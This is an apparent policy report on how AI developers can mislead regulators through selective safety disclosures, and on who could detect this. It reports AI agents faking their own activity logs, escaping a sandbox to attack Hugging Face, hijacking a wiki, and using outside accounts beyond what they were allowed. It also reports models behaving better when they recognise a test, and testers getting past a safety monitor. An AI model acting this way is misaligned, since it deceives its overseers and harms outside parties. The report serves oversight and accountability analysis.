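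Missing tasks can also make a score misleading. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, a test of breaking into web applications, but that technical problems had limited the test to 34 of its 40 challenges. Readers can work out that the full score would have been between about 77% and 92%, depending on the other six. If OpenAI had not disclosed that it ran only 34 challenges, readers would have taken 90% as the score on the whole test.

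Developers are probably most tempted to omit failures of their safeguards. OpenAI's testers found six methods that got past the monitor on every example they tried, and another 132 cases where it failed to block something it should have. The UK government's AI Security Institute found its own method in about ten hours. OpenAI also listed the monitor's "system reliability" as above 99.9%, which appears to describe how often it runs, not how often it is right. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the monitor caught 77.8% of the dangerous requests from users. A company that told a regulator only that its monitor was "more than 99.9% reliable" would be quoting a real figure but badly misleading the regulator.

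A test is contaminated if the model has already seen the questions in training. Contamination usually makes a model look more dangerous than it is on tests of dangerous knowledge, but it makes a model look safer than it is on tests of good behaviour. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse 500 harmful requests and then reports that it refuses 99% of them. The model might refuse only 80% of harmful requests it has never seen. OpenAI said it had measured its model's refusal of harmful hacking requests on data that did not overlap with the training data.

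Companies can also use the word "deploy" to hide how they use a model internally. Under the text of SB 53 in AGORA, deploying a model means making it available to a third party. A developer could therefore truthfully write "we have not deployed this model" even if the model writes much of the code for its successor. Charnock and colleagues propose asking about privileged tasks, such as generating training data or evaluating other models, whether or not customers can also use the model. The EU's code of practice calls for a description of such uses, but they note that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies which details companies have to give.

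Finally, a true statement can become false after an update. OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex without internet access and later let users turn it on. A risk report written at launch could reasonably have relied on the lack of internet access, but it would have been wrong after the change. Developers that sign the EU's code promise to update a model report when they have reason to believe that its argument for the model's safety no longer holds. A developer that knowingly left such a report uncorrected would break that promise but would not necessarily violate the AI Act.

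### One request and two answers

Suppose a developer has a test of 100 questions about fixing failed biology experiments. Its safety framework requires stricter protection for any model that scores 60% or more. The developer's files contain four results.

| Date | Version | Safeguards | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Early snapshot | On | One attempt per question | 38% |
| 2 February | Finished model | On | One attempt per question | 44% |
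| 9 February | Finished model | Off | One attempt per question | 57% |
| 16 February | Finished model | Off | Search tools, best of ten attempts | 71% |

The files also show that the company's filter blocked 980 of 1,000 harmful requests in an automated test, that three of eight outside testers got past the filter, and that about 400 employees use the model without it.

On 1 March the AI Office asks for every result on this test since 1 January, all evidence of how well the safeguards work, and a description of who can use the model without them. The developer could reply:

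> In our standard evaluation, the model scored 44%, well below the 60% threshold in our safety framework. Our filter blocked 98% of harmful requests in automated testing. No customer has access to the model without this filter.

Each sentence in the reply is true, but an official would wrongly conclude that the model cannot reach the threshold, that the filter almost always works, and that nobody uses the model without the filter. The developer has used "standard" to exclude the two highest scores, "automated" to exclude the human testers and "customer" to exclude its own staff, much as Sigma-Aldrich used "formal" and "current". The reply is incomplete because it gives only one of the four scores, and it is misleading because it leads officials to these false conclusions.

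A complete reply would be longer:

> We ran the test four times. An early version scored 38% on 12 January. In February the finished model scored 44% with safeguards on, 57% with them off, and 71% with them off when it also had search tools and ten attempts at each question. The last score is above our 60% threshold. We do not think the model needs stricter protection, because an attacker could not tell which of the ten answers was right. Two of our five reviewers disagreed. The filter blocked 980 of 1,000 harmful requests in automated testing. Three of eight outside testers got past it, and one of their methods still works. About 400 employees can use the model without the filter. We have not tested whether the model helps people in a real laboratory.

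The developer still argues that its model is safe enough, and it may be right. But officials now know about the 71% and can ask the two reviewers why they disagreed.

Whether a reply is incomplete also depends on the wording of the request. If the AI Office had asked only for "relevant biology results", the developer could have argued that a test with ten attempts was unrealistic and therefore irrelevant. The short reply might still have been misleading, but it would have been much harder to call it incomplete.

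### Honest disagreement and negligence

Two honest teams can get different results from the same model. If a model answers 57 of 100 questions correctly, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so its true accuracy could be above or below a 60% threshold.

Differences in method can have much larger effects on scores. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test. Epoch AI, the research group that created the test, ran the released model on it in April 2025 and got about 10%. Epoch suggested several innocent explanations, including that OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems.

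A developer should therefore not be fined just because another team got a higher score or because experts dispute its conclusion. It is negligent when it omits a fact that would change a careful reader's conclusion, and that it knew or would have found with the checks a careful company makes. This follows from the EU's test of what a company "cannot be unaware" of, and California's good-faith exemption is similar. In the example above, the developer may argue that ten attempts are unrealistic, but it must still report the score.

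It is harder to judge whether a report is misleading when models recognise that they are being tested. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports that training o3 to stop secretly breaking rules reduced the rate of such behaviour in tests from 13% to 0.4%. But the paper also found that the trained model recognised more often that it was in a test, and that this awareness reduced the bad behaviour. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use. The paper reports this alongside the 0.4%. A company that published only the 0.4% while holding the same evidence would mislead its readers.

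Whether a developer has been careful depends on what is widely known at the time. A developer that did not look for signs that its model recognised tests could hardly have known better in 2022, but by late 2026 one that reports good behaviour without looking for such signs is probably negligent. A developer that looks with the best methods available and finds nothing has taken enough care, even if later research shows that the model had recognised the tests without giving any sign of it.

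Models can also falsify the records developers rely on. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their own activity logs around the time of their attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, according to Mission Local, which cites an investigation by METR. A company could copy such a log into a submission in good faith. But since this incident is now public, a careful developer would check a model's logs against records the model cannot alter before vouching for them.

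### Disputes over developers' disclosures

Some disputes are about late safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025 and published a short one about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking an international commitment to be transparent about safety. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and had tested the model rigorously. Publication was voluntary at the time, and Google faced no penalty.

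SB 53 now requires developers to publish such information by the day they deploy a model. But its definition of deployment excludes giving outsiders access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. A developer might argue that an "experimental" release to millions of people falls under that exception, although this would stretch the wording.

The main alleged breach of SB 53 is in the Midas Project's complaint about missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classified the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and OpenAI's framework appeared to require protection against deception and sabotage by any model at that level. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" this wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant only models that could also work independently for long periods.

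OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex said the model had not shown the ability to carry out a long plan. The evidence for this was weak, because the company also admitted that it had no robust test for the ability and relied on substitutes. The card also included evidence to the contrary. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, observed the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. This does not prove that the model could have carried out a long plan against its developer, but OpenAI needed a good reason to discount it.

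*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. Nathan Calvin of the AI safety advocacy group Encode did not find the framework ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation and had announced no action on this complaint by early December.

The accusation combines two possible offences. OpenAI may have broken its framework, which SB 53 requires it to follow. It is less likely to have misled anyone about this, because it explained how it interpreted the rule, and that its tests were weak, in the card it published with the model.

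The dispute resumed after the attack on Hugging Face. The models involved had worked independently for days, so Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, reports that other experts thought at least one of the models had reached OpenAI's "critical" level, at which the company had promised to halt development. OpenAI did not directly answer questions about this but promised a technical report. Johnston conceded that the definition left room for argument, because it mentions software flaws "of all severity levels" and outsiders did not know how severe these flaws were. The attack involved later models, so it cannot show that OpenAI's statement about GPT-5.3-Codex was false.

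Two outside AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, could investigate only part of what happened. They examined 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities as early as May. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or the company had responded. Their report was not misleading, because they stated these limits. But a company would mislead readers if it cited such a report as proof that it had responded well.

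California did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to the state's emergency services office. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty to report mostly covers incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. But SB 53 also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke deception. That exception arguably doesn't apply here, because OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. The state would still have to show that the faked logs demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

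Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing. The company had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier, and one expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules could also hold back its competitors.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in August and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to monitor its models robustly and test them in secure environments. It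 also states that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The title page cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

In February, OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card that its monitoring of internal use worked only after the fact and could not prevent harm. OpenAI could cite this disclosure as evidence that it did not hide the weakness, but the state could use it as evidence that the company knew about the problem.

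The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If a company answered a specific request from the AI Office this way, the Commission could seek a fine for an incomplete answer without proving anything about the attack.

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The company said it had cooperated with the Attorney General's office and would continue to. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

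Two other lawsuits have less to do with evaluation reports. Florida sued OpenAI in June for allegedly hiding ChatGPT's risks from the public, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman, claiming company hid ChatGPT risks* (2026). In November, four non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX after a series of incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order against the companies, not damages.

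### Claims that a regulator can disprove

OpenAI could defend itself in February because its framework had no measurable definition of long-range autonomy. The table shows how developers could make some common claims precise enough to disprove.

| Vague claim | More precise version | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| "The model cannot work independently for long" | "In 50 trials, it never completed a task that takes an expert more than eight hours" | The log of one successful trial |
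| "We monitor internal use continuously" | "From January to March, we checked every internal session within 24 hours" | One session without a check |
| "Our safeguards are robust" | "Three of eight testers got past the filter within 40 hours" | A fourth tester's report of success |
| "We tested the model thoroughly" | "This list contains every biology test we ran on any version" | One test that is not on the list |
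| "The risk is low" | "The risk is low, and no run scored above 60%, the level at which we would change our minds" | One run with a higher score |

A regulator still could not prove that the risk was high. It could only show that the developer had misstated the evidence for its verdict, or that the staff who wrote the verdict did not believe it, but either would be enough for a procedural fine.

A claim that a list is complete is easy to disprove once a missing item turns up, but very hard to confirm. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with training data. Researchers have methods for testing whether a model learned from a particular document, but they can hardly tell whether a developer has listed everything if they don't know which documents to look for. A regulator should still require developers to state that their list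 of tests is complete, because otherwise a developer that omits a test can say it never claimed to list them all.

Reporting standards could require this kind of precision from every developer. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed one for chemical and biological tests in *STREAM* (2025), under which developers would state which version of a model they tested, how they drew out its abilities, how many times they ran each test, and what results would have changed their conclusion. The EU's code of practice also calls for at least five random samples of a model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection prevents developers from picking the most reassuring samples.

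A standard also has to define its measurements. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers disclose the share of their internal inference compute used by internally deployed models, averaged over the month before publication. If the period weren't fixed, a company could report the figure for an unusually quiet week.

A common standard would also remove much of the advantage that SB 53 gives to companies with vague frameworks. A company that promises to halt development at a score of 60% can be caught breaking its promise, while one that promises to "take appropriate measures" runs little risk of that.

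A developer can state the version, the number of attempts and the failed runs for any test, including one that nobody has invented yet. Rules can therefore require these details without naming particular tests. The usual objection to fixed rules is that the science changes too quickly and that developers would train their models to pass whichever tests the rules named, which is a good reason not to prescribe particular tests.

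## Who could detect a misleading AI safety submission?

Anyone with access to a released AI model can test it, so outsiders may expose a false claim about its abilities within weeks. False claims about unreleased models, or about how a company uses and protects its models internally, are likely to stay hidden unless an employee reports them or a regulator investigates the company. The AI Office has wide legal powers to investigate, but in mid-2026 only about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety.

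### How the Hugging Face attack became public

The first public report of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face came from the victim, which did not know who had attacked it.

- OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems around the weekend of 11 July.
- On 16 July Hugging Face announced that it had stopped an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had informed law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
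- On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack. Its security team had noticed unusual activity too, but Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two companies made contact. Tom's Hardware puts the delay before OpenAI told Hugging Face at ten days.
- On 28 July OpenAI added that its review had found a small number of other cases, in which its models had used accounts on outside services.
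- On 26 August OpenAI published its full findings, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

Hugging Face could show that an attack had happened, but only OpenAI could explain it. Before the outside reports appeared, the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, noted that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible.

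OpenAI also notified the AI Office, but it is unclear whether it did so before its public announcement. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post (Gao 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that the attack probably falls outside the AI Act's reporting rules, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) considers this incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, while another was a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The case for a duty to report would have been weaker if the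 prototype had been the only model involved.

Outside researchers revealed two more OpenAI incidents that autumn. In the first, agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and written about 18,000 posts there over two months. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September, although its leadership had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Two days later a Commission spokesman confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, but would not say when.

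In the second, researchers reported on 11 September that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software library, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* quotes the Commission as confirming that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws. Euractiv also wrote that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident, but the Commission's statement of 7 September contradicts this.

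In all three cases, the agents left traces on someone else's computers. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, no victim or researcher would have had anything to find. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, the companies their agents had breached, and government evaluators. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that at the end of November, AI companies were still largely deciding how, when and what to report.

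To prove that a developer misled a regulator, an incident must contradict something the developer had said, such as a statement that its test environment was secure.

### What outsiders can see

Researchers can test a released model without the developer's help. They normally get the version with safeguards, however, and cannot see which other versions the developer tested or what it found.

Rivals can run the same tests, and they have a better idea of which results are plausible. A company whose own model scores 70% on a biology test will be suspicious if a rival reports 40% for a similar model. But a rival may not want to draw attention to a kind of test on which its own reports are weak. The AI Office also has less power to question rivals than merger officials do, because a request under Article 91 goes to the provider of the model concerned.

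Businesses that build products on a model use it every day, so they may notice when its behaviour or safeguards change. They have a strong reason to complain if the model is worse than advertised, but much less if it is more dangerous than the developer told the regulator, because this usually costs them nothing. Honeywell exposed Sigma-Aldrich because Honeywell was missing a technology it needed, whereas a company that uses an AI model to answer customers' emails loses nothing if the model can also provide dangerous information about viruses.

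Outside evaluators sometimes see what customers cannot. METR documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies in its Frontier Risk Report, according to The Decoder. But an evaluator that embarrasses a developer may not get access to that developer's unreleased models again.

Courts can force a company to hand over emails and test logs, and can make its staff testify under oath. This is how prosecutors found many of the documents missing from KKR's merger filings, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI could similarly uncover records to check the company's statements about monitoring against. But someone must first know enough to bring a case, and the evidence may take years to emerge.

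### What employees can report

Only employees can contradict every kind of claim a developer makes. They know which test runs the company left out, who can copy a model's weights, and whether anyone objected to a release. Insiders have helped regulators in other industries. Koivula and Koch, in a guide to EU whistleblowing law, note that the US Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower programme has led to more than $6.3 billion in monetary sanctions since 2010. But no whistleblower is known to have helped in the Facebook, General Electric or Sigma-Aldrich cases.

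California forbids developers to retaliate against any employee who tells the authorities about a suspected breach of SB 53. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that such breaches include misleading statements about a company's safety framework. Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, but it is unclear how many people this group includes.

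An employee does not have to be right, but must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. This may be difficult when they report a misleading statement, because SB 53 exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An engineer may know that a safety report leaves out the highest score without knowing why the managers left it out.

Under California's Labor Code, a safety employee who is dismissed after reporting a concern has to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also let safety staff report concerns anonymously within the company, and must share those reports every quarter with directors and senior managers, except anyone accused in them. A director who had read an employee's report that a company risk report was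 false could hardly claim later to have believed the risk report.

The law has three important gaps:

- It does not protect contractors, although developers often use them to test models. Legislators removed them from the bill, as the California State Assembly's analysis records.
- It does not protect outside evaluators, either when they report a problem or when they help a government investigation.
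- The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as a large developer. The threat of a lawsuit by the employee, who can claim damages, probably matters more.

EU law protects more people. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act. It protects contractors, suppliers, job applicants and former staff as well as employees, and the employer must prove that any punishment was unrelated to the report. However, Koivula and Koch point out that the directive protects people only if EU law governs their working relationship. They also think it is unclear whether the directive covers risks that arise only from a company's internal use of a model, and some member states may be slow to update their own laws.

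Most of the people who know how American developers test their models work in the United States. Suppose an engineer in San Francisco, with a Californian contract, discovers that her employer sent the AI Office a false model report. The directive probably does not protect her. California's rules for safety staff protect reports to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority, but do not mention foreign regulators. If the company has made the same false claim in public, she can safely report that to the Attorney General. If the claim appears only in a confidential EU filing, her main protection is anonymity, which may not help much if only a few people knew about the test.

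### How to reach the AI Office

The AI Office has three channels for complaints and tips, but none is meant for an independent researcher who finds a false claim about a general-purpose model.

- The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors and shareholders. They can send documents anonymously in any EU language and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.
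- A second channel is for businesses that build AI systems on someone else's model. They can complain that its provider has broken the Act's rules on documentation, risk assessment, security or incident reports. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires them to identify themselves and give reasons. A small company that depends on the model may not want to accuse its supplier by name.
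- The general complaint tool is open to everyone, but only for complaints about AI systems, the products built on models. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* tells users not to submit complaints about breaches of Articles 53 to 55, the rules for general-purpose models.

A researcher can still publish the finding or write to the AI Office. A rival can use the second channel if it also sells a product built on the model. In merger cases, officials ask customers and competitors what they know. The AI Office could informally ask researchers too, since they are otherwise likely to announce their findings online without telling the office.

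### What the AI Office can inspect

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can test a model itself or have independent experts do it if the information it requested is insufficient or if it wants to investigate systemic risks. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office may begin with a structured dialogue about the provider's internal tests and safeguards. A provider that refuses access can be fined.

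The regulation that took effect in August 2026 makes this power much more useful. The European Commission may demand access to a model's source code, its weights and the computers that run it, at every level available to the provider's own employees. Officials may also inspect and change the system's state while using it. They could therefore test a version without safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do.

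The Commission can also order the provider to turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. Otherwise, a developer could see which questions officials were asking and adjust the model before they finished, cheating much as Volkswagen did.

Independent experts may be hard to find. When the Commission chooses them, it must consider whether they have had a contract with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. This requirement protects against the conflict of interest that corrupted the pollution audits in Gujarat. But the people who know most about testing frontier models often learned by working with the companies that make them. The regulation does not automatically exclude these people, so the Commission will have to weigh their experience against their independence.

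If officials find an urgent danger, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens a formal case. It needs only preliminary evidence of a breach and a risk of serious damage. This could make lying less profitable, because the developer might lose its advantage long before the Commission decided on a fine.

Article 92 gives officials access to the model, but not to the company's emails or old test logs. They can request those records under Article 91, but must then trust the developer to hand over everything.

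An evaluation also cannot show why a developer considered its tests sufficient. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers make important decisions about what "safe" means and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose them as decisions. She also mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies. Such teams could watch the companies make some of these decisions.

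The second limit is that the Act may not cover a model that a company never puts on the market. The dispute over the Hugging Face attack is partly about this. If Küsters's reading of the exemption is right, the office might have no power to evaluate the models it most needs its own evidence about.

### Forty people

The AI Office had more than 140 staff in mid-2026, including more than 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. These figures come from Henna Virkkunen's answer to a member of the European Parliament, and no newer ones have been widely reported.

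The office has gained outside help since then. When enforcement began in August, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts had held its first meeting. It also named Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as the office's lead scientific adviser. The experts can advise and raise alerts, but they are not full-time inspectors. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

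OpenAI's testers spent more than 3,500 hours trying to get past one safety monitor. If each of the unit's 40 employees works about 1,700 hours a year, repeating that test would take about 5% of the unit's time. The unit could do this for a few suspicious claims, but not for every safeguard at every company. It also has to read reports, follow up incidents and prepare cases, so it will have to rely heavily on tips to decide what to test.

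### Which claims could be contradicted

The table compares five kinds of claim. The times are rough estimates and assume that no employee comes forward earlier.

| Claim | Example | Who could contradict it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities of a released model | "It cannot score above 60% on this biology test" | Researchers, rivals, customers, outside evaluators, AI Office, staff | Days to months after release |
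| Abilities of an unreleased model | "Our research model cannot work alone for a day" | Staff, evaluators the company invites, perhaps the AI Office | After release, or never |
| Internal use | "We check every internal session within 24 hours" | Staff, courts, the AI Office if it gets the logs, victims if an agent escapes | Weeks or months after an incident, otherwise perhaps never |
| Security | "Only 12 people can copy the weights" | Staff, security contractors, investigators after a theft | After a theft, perhaps years later |
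| Governance | "No reviewer objected to the release" | Staff, directors, courts | Often years, through a lawsuit or a former employee |

Detection is likely only for the first kind of claim. For the other four, it depends mainly on insiders, or on an accident that reveals the problem outside the company. A developer that wanted to mislead a regulator could therefore admit that its model can help with a cyberattack, since researchers could disprove a denial, and falsely claim that it monitors the model closely.

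The AI Act's maximum fine would therefore deter some lies much better than others. If a false claim about monitoring has a 10% chance of being discovered and one about a released model has a 75% chance, the fine could outweigh a loss up to 27 times as large for the claim about the released model, provided the lie is discovered early enough that the developer still suffers the loss.

### Are AI models easier to check than mergers?

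There is a good argument that misleading claims about released AI models are easier to detect than the false statements General Electric and Facebook made to the Commission. General Electric's turbine existed only in plans when the company denied developing it, so officials could not examine it. Thousands of people can use a released AI model and repeat its developer's tests, and one successful demonstration can disprove a claim that the model is incapable of something. Epoch AI tested OpenAI's o3 model in the month of its release, whereas the Commission took about 22 months to discover Facebook's false answer.

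Having more testers also makes detection more likely. If 20 research teams each have an independent 10% chance of finding a false claim, there is an 88% chance that at least one finds it (1 − 0.9²⁰). They may find it while customers are still using the model, so the developer could suffer the loss it tried to avoid.

The argument is weaker for dangerous abilities, because the teams normally all have to work with the same safeguards, so their chances of catching a misleading answer are not independent. Take the developer that reported a biology score of 44% and left out the 71% it had measured with the safeguards off. Twenty teams that tested the public version might all get about 44% and seem to confirm the misleading answer. The AI Office could find the higher score by using Article 92 to test the model without safeguards.

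Outside researchers can attack the same developer's filter themselves, so they could discover fairly quickly that people can get past it. They could not discover that 400 employees used the model without the filter, so the regulator would need an employee to report it or would have to ask the developer the right question.

A retest can also raise suspicion of a false submission without proving it. If researchers get 71% a year after release, higher than the developer reported, they may have used better tools than the developer had. Officials would still need the developer's logs to show that it knew about the higher score, but they could use the retest to decide which logs to request.

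Finally, outsiders can retest only what a company releases. The public has no more access to an internal model, such as Anthropic's Model 2, than it had to General Electric's plans, and the company may never launch a product that would reveal whether its submission was misleading.

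## What should accompany the fine?

A fine for misleading submissions would work best if developers also had to keep their raw test records, open a random sample of them to the regulator and correct statements that turn out to be wrong. These measures would make a lie more likely to be discovered, which higher fines alone would not. Government testing and independent audits would make regulators less dependent on what developers tell them, but neither can yet replace truthful answers.

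Several of these measures appear in a bill, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under the bill, developers could not knowingly make inaccurate statements or "convey a false impression" in the reports they publish with new models. Large developers would also send the Department of Commerce summaries of risks from internal use every three months. The general federal statute on false statements would cover these summaries, but the bill's ban would not.

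### The amount

A fine for a false submission should come on top of any fine for the unsafe model. Otherwise, a developer that already expects the maximum fine for its model loses nothing more by hiding the evidence. The Commission has fined a company twice over one merger before. It fined Marine Harvest €10 million for failing to notify its takeover and another €10 million for completing it without approval, and the Court of Justice upheld both fines in 2020. Companies object that this punishes them twice for the same conduct. That objection was stronger for Marine Harvest than it would be for an AI developer, because a company that completes a merger without notifying it automatically breaks both rules, whereas a developer can release an unsafe model without lying about it.

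With published guidelines, developers could estimate the fine for a lie. The CMA, the British merger authority, has published a policy on procedural fines, but the European Commission's regulation on AI Act proceedings contains no method for setting the amount. Guidelines could set the starting fine at what the developer stood to gain, divided by the chance of discovery. If a false answer saved a developer €50 million and the regulator catches about one such lie in four, the fine would start at €200 million.

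If the fine is calculated from the developer's gain and the chance of discovery, a company that weighed the fine against the gain would find lying unprofitable, unless the calculated fine exceeded the legal cap. The usual objection, that a company that knows the fine can decide whether a lie is worth it, would therefore apply only in those capped cases. The harder problem is that nobody knows the chance of discovery and developers would dispute any estimate of their gain, so officials would have to work with rough bands.

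Fixed caps on fines, such as California's $1 million, hardly matter to the largest developers. A company with $10 billion in yearly revenue takes in that much in about 53 minutes. If the state proves half of all lies, but only after the company has profited from them, the fine deters only lies worth less than $500,000 to the company. The publicity from a legal finding might penalize the company more than the fine does, by driving away customers or helping people who sue it.

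The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called even a $1 million fine "excessive" for a possible paperwork error, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But $1 million is the maximum, and the fine depends on how severe the violation is.

Lawmakers have at least two other ways to make penalties grow with the company or the offence, besides the EU's percentage of turnover:

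- **Daily penalties.** The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million for each day a violation continues. A false statement that stood for 300 days could cost $300 million, or 3% of turnover for a company with $10 billion. But if a court decided that the violation was complete on the day of publication, the maximum would be $1 million.
- **Training costs.** SB 1047, a Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, set penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for repeat offences. These applied to models that caused or threatened serious harm, but lawmakers could use the same scale for false statements.

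### A named executive

A regulator can require a senior manager to sign a statement that a submission is correct and complete. Managers who have to sign are more likely to question their staff closely first, and they cannot easily claim later that they had nothing to do with the document.

The best-known precedent for punishing executives personally is America's Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires chief executives and finance chiefs to certify their companies' financial reports, and those who wilfully certify a false one face up to 20 years in prison. Convictions are hard to win. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under this rule, although his former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud. Britain's Online Safety Act is closer to AI regulation. The regulator, Ofcom, can require an online platform to name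 a senior manager who is responsible for its answer to an information request. That manager can go to prison for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent a false answer.

A signature achieves little if nobody checks the information it vouches for. General Electric's representative signed the declaration in its false merger notification, and a KKR executive certified a filing that left out a report he had recently seen.

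The wording matters too, because American perjury law does not cover statements that are true but misleading. Take the developer that told the AI Office its model had scored 44% in its "standard evaluation" and left out a score of 71%. An executive could truthfully swear to every sentence in that reply. The executive could not truthfully sign this statement:

> This list contains every run of the test since 1 January. I have asked the head of each testing team whether anything is missing, and I know of no result that contradicts our conclusion.

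The strongest objection to personal liability is that no executive can check thousands of test runs, so the law would punish whoever happened to sign. Cautious people might refuse the job, and a company might give it to someone who knows very little. The statement above partly addresses this objection, because it covers what the executive asked and knew. Lawmakers could also reserve criminal penalties for executives who knew that the statement was false or deliberately avoided finding out, and rely on the company's fine for honest mistakes.

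American legislators have considered several versions of this idea. One draft of California's SB 1047 required a yearly certificate of compliance, signed under penalty of perjury by the chief technology officer or someone more senior. Legislators later replaced the threat of perjury with civil penalties. The New York State Senate's 2025 text of the RAISE Act required developers to name senior staff responsible for compliance. Illinois's *SB3444* would make it a violation in itself to leave a material fact out of a developer's certificate to the Attorney General, though the certificate only confirms that the developer has entered into a required agreement.

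Under the FRONTIER Act, the auditor's lead partner would have to certify that the audit report is accurate and omits nothing material. No executive at the developer would sign it, although the developer's staff know much more about what the auditor did not see.

### Corrections and discounts

Companies rarely update their disclosures after an AI incident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The filings covered about half of the incidents, and companies revised their filings specifically in response to only 1%. This suggests that regulators cannot count on developers to correct old safety reports unprompted. It does not prove that the companies broke the law, since many incidents are too small to matter to investors.

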